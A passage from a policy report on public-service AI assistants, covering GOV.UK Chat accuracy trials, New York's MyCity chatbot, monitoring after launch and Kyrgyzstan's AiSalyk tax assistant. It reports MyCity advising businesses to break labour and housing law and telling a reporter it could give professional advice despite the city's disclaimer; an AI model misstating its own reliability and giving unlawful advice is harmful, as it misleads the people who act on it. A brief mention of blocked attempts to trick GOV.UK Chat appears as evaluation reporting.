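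Officials do not seem to have publicly replied to Ahn yet, though the piece is only a few days old. If Kazakhstan ever offered eGov GPT to Kyrgyzstan, Kyzmat would still have to run the test in Kyrgyz, because good scores in Kazakh and Russian would cover only half of what it needs.

### The GOV.UK Chat trials

The UK has published a much fuller account of its tests. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. In an early survey of 157 users, nearly 70% found its answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

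Two larger public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions. Later, 641 people used a version inside the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 more. In the web pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, gave 99 people five timed tasks each, and had 15 people keep diaries for a week. In the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the assistant's scope.

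Accuracy rose from 76% to 90% between the first and latest measurements. Subject experts and automated tools mark the answers, and many of those marked inaccurate address only part of the question. The assistant answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only questions it answered, then about 79% of questions within its scope get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90), which is still useful.

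Users' opinions hardly changed while accuracy improved. In the follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied, about the same as in the first experiment. The app pilot's survey had only 45 responses, so if both percentages come from it, the true share who found the assistant useful could be from 59% to 84%. Kyzmat should ask users whether the assistant was clear and quick, and have testers check its accuracy.

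The Government Digital Service judges each change to GOV.UK Chat on six criteria, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Answers must follow the official pages that the search found, address the question, get the facts right, include every necessary detail, be consistent and avoid inappropriate content. A change has to improve at least one criterion without making any of the others worse. This rule would suit Kyzmat, because a change that makes answers shorter and clearer may also drop a required document from the list.

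GDS also found that users accepted the average wait of 10.7 seconds for an answer, but were more satisfied when researchers simulated faster replies. Users tried 508 times to trick the assistant into giving harmful or inappropriate answers, and its safeguards blocked every attempt. For Tunduk, I would worry more about honest users getting an incomplete list than about people trying to trick the assistant.

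GDS opened the assistant to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026. The app had 563,000 registered users by then, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), and they have to opt in to use the chat. GDS doesn't appear to have published an accuracy figure from live use since the May launch.

The most useful evidence since the GOV.UK chatbot's launch comes from an outside group, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which asked it common tax questions the same month. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), it answered a question about declaring £5,000 of bank interest well. But it wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would not incur capital gains tax, when such a gift can be taxed.

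A third answer was only partly right. Asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to return a winter heating payment, the assistant began with an unqualified "No", which is correct only if the person's total income stays under £35,000. The answer then suggested checking the threshold, but a hurried reader might well have stopped at the first line. Kyzmat's testers should score both the first sentence alone and the whole answer.

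LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, though it asked only tax questions and used a much smaller sample. Canada's tax agency also reported about 90% for the generative version of Charlie, in tests before its release in November 2025. The two 90% figures aren't comparable because the agencies used different questions and probably different standards. A Kyrgyz figure would be just as hard to compare unless Kyzmat published its questions and marking rules.

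### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with city rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to give trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that it was advising people to break the law. It told businesses they could take a cut of workers' tips and refuse cash, and told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

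The reporters chose their questions to find errors, so their findings don't show how often errors occur. But the questions were ordinary, and any business owner might have acted on the answers. Fifty questions from a labour inspector and a housing lawyer would probably have exposed the problem before launch.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use its replies as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. A lawyer asked whether tenants could withhold rent if a landlord didn't make repairs, and it said no. When reporters repeated the lawyer's question word for word, they got two very different replies.

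Later the city improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget savings, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, with a notice that its "beta test has ended".

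The chatbot was a small part of a project, also called MyCity, on which the city had spent $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the city had managed the project poorly. The city remained open to AI after the failure. By July, City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) was reporting calls both to expand and to restrict the use of AI.

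New York left the chatbot up for almost two years after the reporters published their findings. Kyzmat could avoid a similar delay by deciding before launch how it will respond to a serious error. The simplest rule would be to switch off the assistant's answers about the affected service the same day and show the official text until someone has fixed the record. Users could still ask about everything else.

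### Watching the assistant after launch

Real users will ask things that no tester thought of, so Kyzmat has to keep checking the answers after launch. Staff could read a random sample of conversations each week, with names removed, and score them the same way as the test questions. With 100 conversations and an error rate of 5%, they would find about five mistakes a week. They should also read a much larger share of the answers that tell someone they aren't entitled to something or have missed a deadline.

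GDS has software that continuously checks live conversations and flags possible problems for people to review. It also uses language models to mark test answers. Kyzmat could do both, but a model that reads Kyrgyz less well than Russian may miss mistakes in Kyrgyz, so native speakers should regularly check its marking.

Complaints are useful, but they are more likely to reveal slow service than wrong answers. Complaints about the Canadian tax agency's contact centres rose by 145% from 2021–22, according to the Auditor General of Canada. Over about the same period, the share of callers who reached an agent within 15 minutes fell from 54% to 18%. Callers notice a long wait immediately, but they may not notice a wrong answer for months. If the Tunduk assistant receives few complaints, that may only be because its mistakes are hard to spot.

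Repeated questions reveal some of these mistakes. A user who asks for the same thing three times in different words probably hasn't had a useful answer, even if she never presses the complaint button. Each week, Kyzmat could list the services with the most repeated questions and review those first. Often the service description will lack the everyday name people use for the service, which takes minutes to add.

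The number of conversations the assistant finishes alone measures how much work it takes off staff, but not how many of its answers are right. According to figures from Ukraine's government app, Diia, cited in UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement*, the app's AI helps with 90% of requests and has resolved a million conversations without an operator. A conversation in which a widow was wrongly told that she had no claim could count as resolved.

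Failed applications are a better measure because they show what happened after the chat. Agencies could tell Kyzmat how many applications for each service they reject or return for missing documents. If that number rises after the launch for one service and stays flat for the others, the assistant may be leaving a required document off its list for that service. Clerks could also note when a visitor shows them a wrong answer from the assistant. Neither check requires Kyzmat to link chats to people's names.

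When an agency changes a rule, Kyzmat should rerun every test question that depends on it, on the morning the change takes effect. When developers change the model or its instructions, they should rerun the whole set in both languages, because a change that improves some answers can break others.

Kyzmat should publish the results even if it decides that the assistant isn't high-risk and the law doesn't require publication. A useful one-page table would give the date, the number of questions, the share answered, the share fully right and the number of serious errors, separately for Kyrgyz, Russian and mixed-language questions. Kyzmat could keep the current questions secret but release some old ones with their answers, so that journalists and lawyers could check the marking. The first results might be embarrassing, but Kazakhstan's later scores are more believable because it also disclosed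 its first score of 48.2%.

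## Extending assistants to tax, health, education and other sectors

Kyrgyzstan's tax service already runs an AI assistant that does for taxes roughly what Kyzmat has promised for government services in general. People can also ask government assistants about the law and investment rules. Officials have so far announced only plans for assistants in medicine, education and agriculture. The state also uses AI to check people, not just to advise them.

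| System | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AiSalyk | Advises taxpayers | Open since September 2026 |
| Jardam.kg | Advises on legal problems | Open since early 2025 |
| Invest Kyrgyz AI Bot | Advises investors | Open since December 2025 |
| AI-Küzöt | Looks for tax fraud and rates taxpayers' risk | In use |
| Driving-exam monitoring | Watches the exams | In use |
| New tax-risk module | Compares customs, bank and tax records | Tests planned for February 2027 |
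| AI for medicine, education and agriculture | Not yet described | Promised in April 2026 |

### The programme for AI in every sector

In April 2026 the minister of digital development said that a programme called "AI in every sector" would cover medicine, education and agriculture. Kabar's account of his speech includes no projects, budget or dates. The minister spoke separately about personal assistants for every citizen, so the programme may consist of software for doctors, teachers and agronomists rather than for the public.

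It is also unclear who will run it. Within weeks the government was winding up his ministry and moving its functions to the Presidential Administration, according to Akchabar's *Control over “Kyrgyztelecom” has been transferred to the Administrative Office* (2026). Kyzmat is also under the Presidential Administration, so the programme and the Tunduk assistant may end up with the same parent body, which would make them easier to plan together. But the programme may also lapse, as promises often do when the ministry that made them is closed.

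The Tunduk assistant should cover part of these sectors anyway, because the app already issues some medical certificates and has a livestock service. According to the FAO, the livestock service draws on the national system for identifying and tracing animals. A description of that service could help a farmer check that his cows are registered, but he would need a vet to find out why one has stopped eating.

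Health and education have the same division between explaining paperwork and giving advice. Kyzmat can explain which documents a school or clinic requires, using the same method as for passports. Advice on symptoms or a child's reading would need different sources and experts, and a wrong answer about symptoms could kill someone. The Tunduk assistant should refer anyone who describes an illness to a doctor.

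### What the tax service launched, and when

News reports presented the tax assistant as new three times in 14 months. The first time, in September 2025, it was a trial version that Salyk Service, the state institution that handles the tax service's software, had put on the messaging app Telegram. Salyk Service promised to add the assistant to its Salyk mobile app by the New Year, according to Kutueva.

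A year later, in the last week of September 2026, the tax service opened AiSalyk to the public on its website and in the taxpayer's online account. Reports of the launch don't mention the mobile app, so the tax service may not have added it there as promised.

On 24 November 2026, tax officials demonstrated an AI adviser to journalists at a staff meeting, and Вечерний Бишкек reported that AI had begun advising taxpayers. The article doesn't name the adviser, but it was almost certainly AiSalyk, launched two months earlier, because it did the same job on the same website and in the same online account.

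### What AiSalyk answers

At the demonstration, the assistant answered questions about registering as a sole trader and about tax breaks for the sewing industry. It gives step-by-step explanations and tax rates, and cites the relevant legal provisions. According to Kabar, it explains the Tax Code, the regulations under it and the tax service's own orders in plainer language, then suggests what to do next.

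The tax service launched a database called Salyk Kengesh at the same time. It contains the service's orders and their annexes, with the start and end dates of each rule. Officials expect it to save public money by reducing the need for paid legal databases. They don't appear to have explained whether AiSalyk searches it, though this seems likely because the two were built at the same time.

The dates when a law was in force matter more for tax than for passports, because a trader filling in last year's return needs last year's rate, whereas passport applicants only need the current rules. If the rate had since changed and the system stored only the current law, it would give her the wrong rate and cite a real law for it.

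The tax service also removed duplicate sections when it rebuilt its website that week, K-News reported. This should help AiSalyk if it draws on the site, because fewer official pages can contradict each other. Kyzmat could likewise remove overlapping service descriptions.

On the public website, AiSalyk can explain tax rules. In the taxpayer's account, it can also use the tax information available about the user's business. Officials said in November that it doesn't disclose tax secrets. Showing a firm its own figures is compatible with that, because they aren't secret from the firm. But an accountant may handle a dozen firms, and the assistant must not include one client's figures in an answer about another.

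With access to a firm's records, a tax assistant can answer questions that can't be answered from the Tax Code alone, such as what is wrong with a particular invoice. Business owners and accountants in Uzbekistan can ask the tax assistant AI SOLIQ why an electronic invoice has fallen into the "red" category, or have it explain their tax rating, according to UZA's *Soliq savollariga javobni endi sun’iy intellekt beradi* (2026).

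The Kyrgyz tax service doesn't appear to have published how many people use AiSalyk, how often its answers are right or which languages it works in. It very likely works in Russian and probably in Kyrgyz. Its accuracy is harder to guess, but Kazakhstan's tax assistant scored 60% in tests, which is a reason to check. AiSalyk is evidence that a Kyrgyz agency can take an assistant from trial to public release in a year, but there is little evidence so far on whether taxpayers should trust its answers.

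Jardam.kg, the justice ministry's legal portal, has a more cautious design. It gives ready-made answers when it has them and passes other questions to a specially trained chat model. Citizens can also phone a lawyer, according to Kabar. The same order would suit the Tunduk assistant, with clerks in place of the lawyers.

### AI that checks people

A trader who gets bad advice from AiSalyk can at least check it against the law it cites, but a mistake by a system that rates taxpayers could lead to an inspection of an honest firm, and the owner may never learn why.

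Kyrgyzstan's tax-fraud system, AI-Küzöt, analyses supply chains, compares goods and costs, and builds a risk profile of each taxpayer. President Sadyr Japarov said this work used to take months by hand, according to Akchabar's *From taxes to driver's licenses* (2026).

The status of a second system, Kezet, is less clear. In November 2025 the head of the tax service, Almambet Shykmamatov, said it would track every product from factory or border to checkout, replace the tax inspector and eliminate the human factor. He promised a test launch in January 2026, followed by six months of adjustment, according to Kabar's *Kyrgyz Tax Service* (2025). But Salyk Service described Kezet as an analytical tool that developers had already integrated in 2025, and said AI would enter tax audits in 2026, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan to implement artificial intelligence in tax audits in 2026*.

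In November 2026 Shykmamatov announced an AI module that will compare customs declarations, bank transfers and tax returns. Вечерний Бишкек reported that the tax service plans to test it in February 2027 and launch it in June or July. The module could be a third system or Kezet, delayed by about a year.

Shykmamatov wants it because his staff could check only 15% of taxpayers even if they worked day and night. Software can check everybody, but it will also flag many honest firms. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 firms hide income, and the software catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 1,800 firms that hide income and 4,900 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged firms would be honest.

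In this example, though, the software flags only 6,700 firms, and at 15% the staff could check 15,000. An inspector could therefore review every flagged case before anyone contacted the firm, which weakens the argument for removing people altogether. Shykmamatov also argues that inspectors who choose which firms to check can demand bribes to skip them. The tax service could prevent much of this by having the software choose the firms and an inspector decide what to do about them and record the reasons.

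Japarov made a similar case for AI in driving tests, saying it monitors the exam and eliminates subjective interference. It isn't clear whether the AI marks the candidate or only watches how the examiner runs the test. If it marks candidates, a good driver who fails will know at once and can ask for a review, but a bad driver who passes won't complain, even though the mistake puts other people on the road at risk.

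In March 2024 the state enterprise Infocom also began developing an AI system to analyse video from public service centres and check what employees do, according to UzA. If managers used it to reward speed, clerks would have a reason to hurry the confused visitors who need the most time.

The tax service should keep its adviser, AiSalyk, separate from its fraud systems. A trader who asks AiSalyk about the penalty for undeclared income may have found an old mistake and want to correct it. If her question went into her risk profile, she and others would soon stop asking. There is no sign that the tax service uses questions this way, and it could reassure people by publicly ruling out the practice.

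### One workshop and four assistants

A seamstress in Osh who wants to open a workshop in her house and hire two people can ask AiSalyk about registering as a sole trader and about tax breaks for sewing, the two subjects in the November demonstration. She might try Jardam.kg for employment law. If she needs proof that she owns the house, the Tunduk assistant should direct her to the right property extract. The National Investment Agency also has a bot that answers questions about benefits and preferences in Kyrgyz, Russian and English, according to *National Investment Agency launches AI bot to support business* (Osmonalieva, 2025).

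She would have to know that all four exist and work out for herself what to do first. Even if each answered correctly, none would have her whole plan, so she might register and hire her two workers before learning what she owes them as an employer.

If each of the four assistants gives a complete answer nine times in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, she gets four complete answers only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ = 0.656). A single assistant could make just as many mistakes on each part, but she would ask only once, and its developers could test the whole plan as one question.

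Separate assistants can also give conflicting answers. AiSalyk and the investment bot both answer questions about tax breaks or other benefits, and different agencies presumably maintain the texts they draw on. If a tax break for sewing workshops expired and only the tax service updated its text, a workshop owner could get two different answers on the same day and would prefer the one that saved her money.

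Once a workshop is running, a specialist assistant is more useful to its owner than a general one. If she asks why her tax bill has risen since last quarter, or whether a different tax regime would suit her if sales doubled, the Tunduk assistant couldn't answer from a service description. AiSalyk might, because it works from tax law and can use information about her business. The tax service also has staff who can tell whether the answer is right.

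Kazakhstan has moved toward a shared assistant for citizens while keeping business services separate. An earlier plan was to build 50 AI agents with government agencies by the end of 2026 and let people choose among them in the eGov Mobile app, according to Astana Hub. Users would have had to work out which agent covered their question, whereas the shared assistant, eGov GPT, selects the service for them. Entrepreneurs have a separate app, eGov Business, where they can register a firm, open an account and get licences, Тастанова reports. About 35,000 use it each month, according to primeminister.kz.

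### One entrance, with specialists behind it

Kyrgyzstan could combine the two by having people take their questions to the Tunduk assistant and keeping AiSalyk to answer the tax ones. The Tunduk assistant would split the seamstress's question into parts and pass the tax part to AiSalyk. It would then show her the answers in the order she has to act on them and name the agency responsible for each.

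To work across sectors, the assistants need to share their official texts. The tax service should maintain a single text of the rules on tax breaks, which both the Tunduk assistant and the investment bot would use. Then an expired tax break would disappear from every assistant at once. A mistake in the shared text would also reach all of them, so agencies would need to check changes before publishing them.

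Kyzmat already has one of the powers it needs to connect the assistants. In March 2026 the cabinet made it the certification centre for the national digital ecosystem, according to Akchabar's *Kyzmat has been given a key role in Kyrgyzstan's digital ecosystem* (2026). Kyzmat issues certificates that agencies' servers use to prove their identity to each other, so AiSalyk could confirm that a question came from the Tunduk app. These certificates do not cover the seamstress's own login. She should have to log in only once, and AiSalyk should open her tax records only if her question requires them and she agrees.

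Naming the agency beside each answer would also make it clearer who is responsible for a mistake. Tax raises a further problem because the service that gives the advice also imposes the fines. If AiSalyk wrongly told the seamstress she owed nothing, the tax service could later demand the tax and a penalty. Officials describe the assistant's information as explanatory, which suggests they don't regard it as binding. A fair rule would still require her to pay the tax but waive the penalty if she could show a saved copy of the answer.

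Agencies that shared one system could split the cost of servers, speech software, security and the model itself, but they would still have to pay tax specialists to check the tax answers in both languages. A shared system can also fail for every agency at once, which is a good reason to keep AiSalyk available on the tax website as well.

Most agencies don't need a specialist assistant. An office that issues five kinds of certificate can give Kyzmat a good description of each and a contact person. A specialist assistant makes sense where many questions depend on the user's own records or need trained staff to answer, as in tax and probably medicine.

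Kyzmat could start before the systems are connected. When a user asks the Tunduk assistant a tax question, it could open AiSalyk with the question already typed in for the user to check and send. Sole-trader registration would be a good first subject because AiSalyk already covers it.
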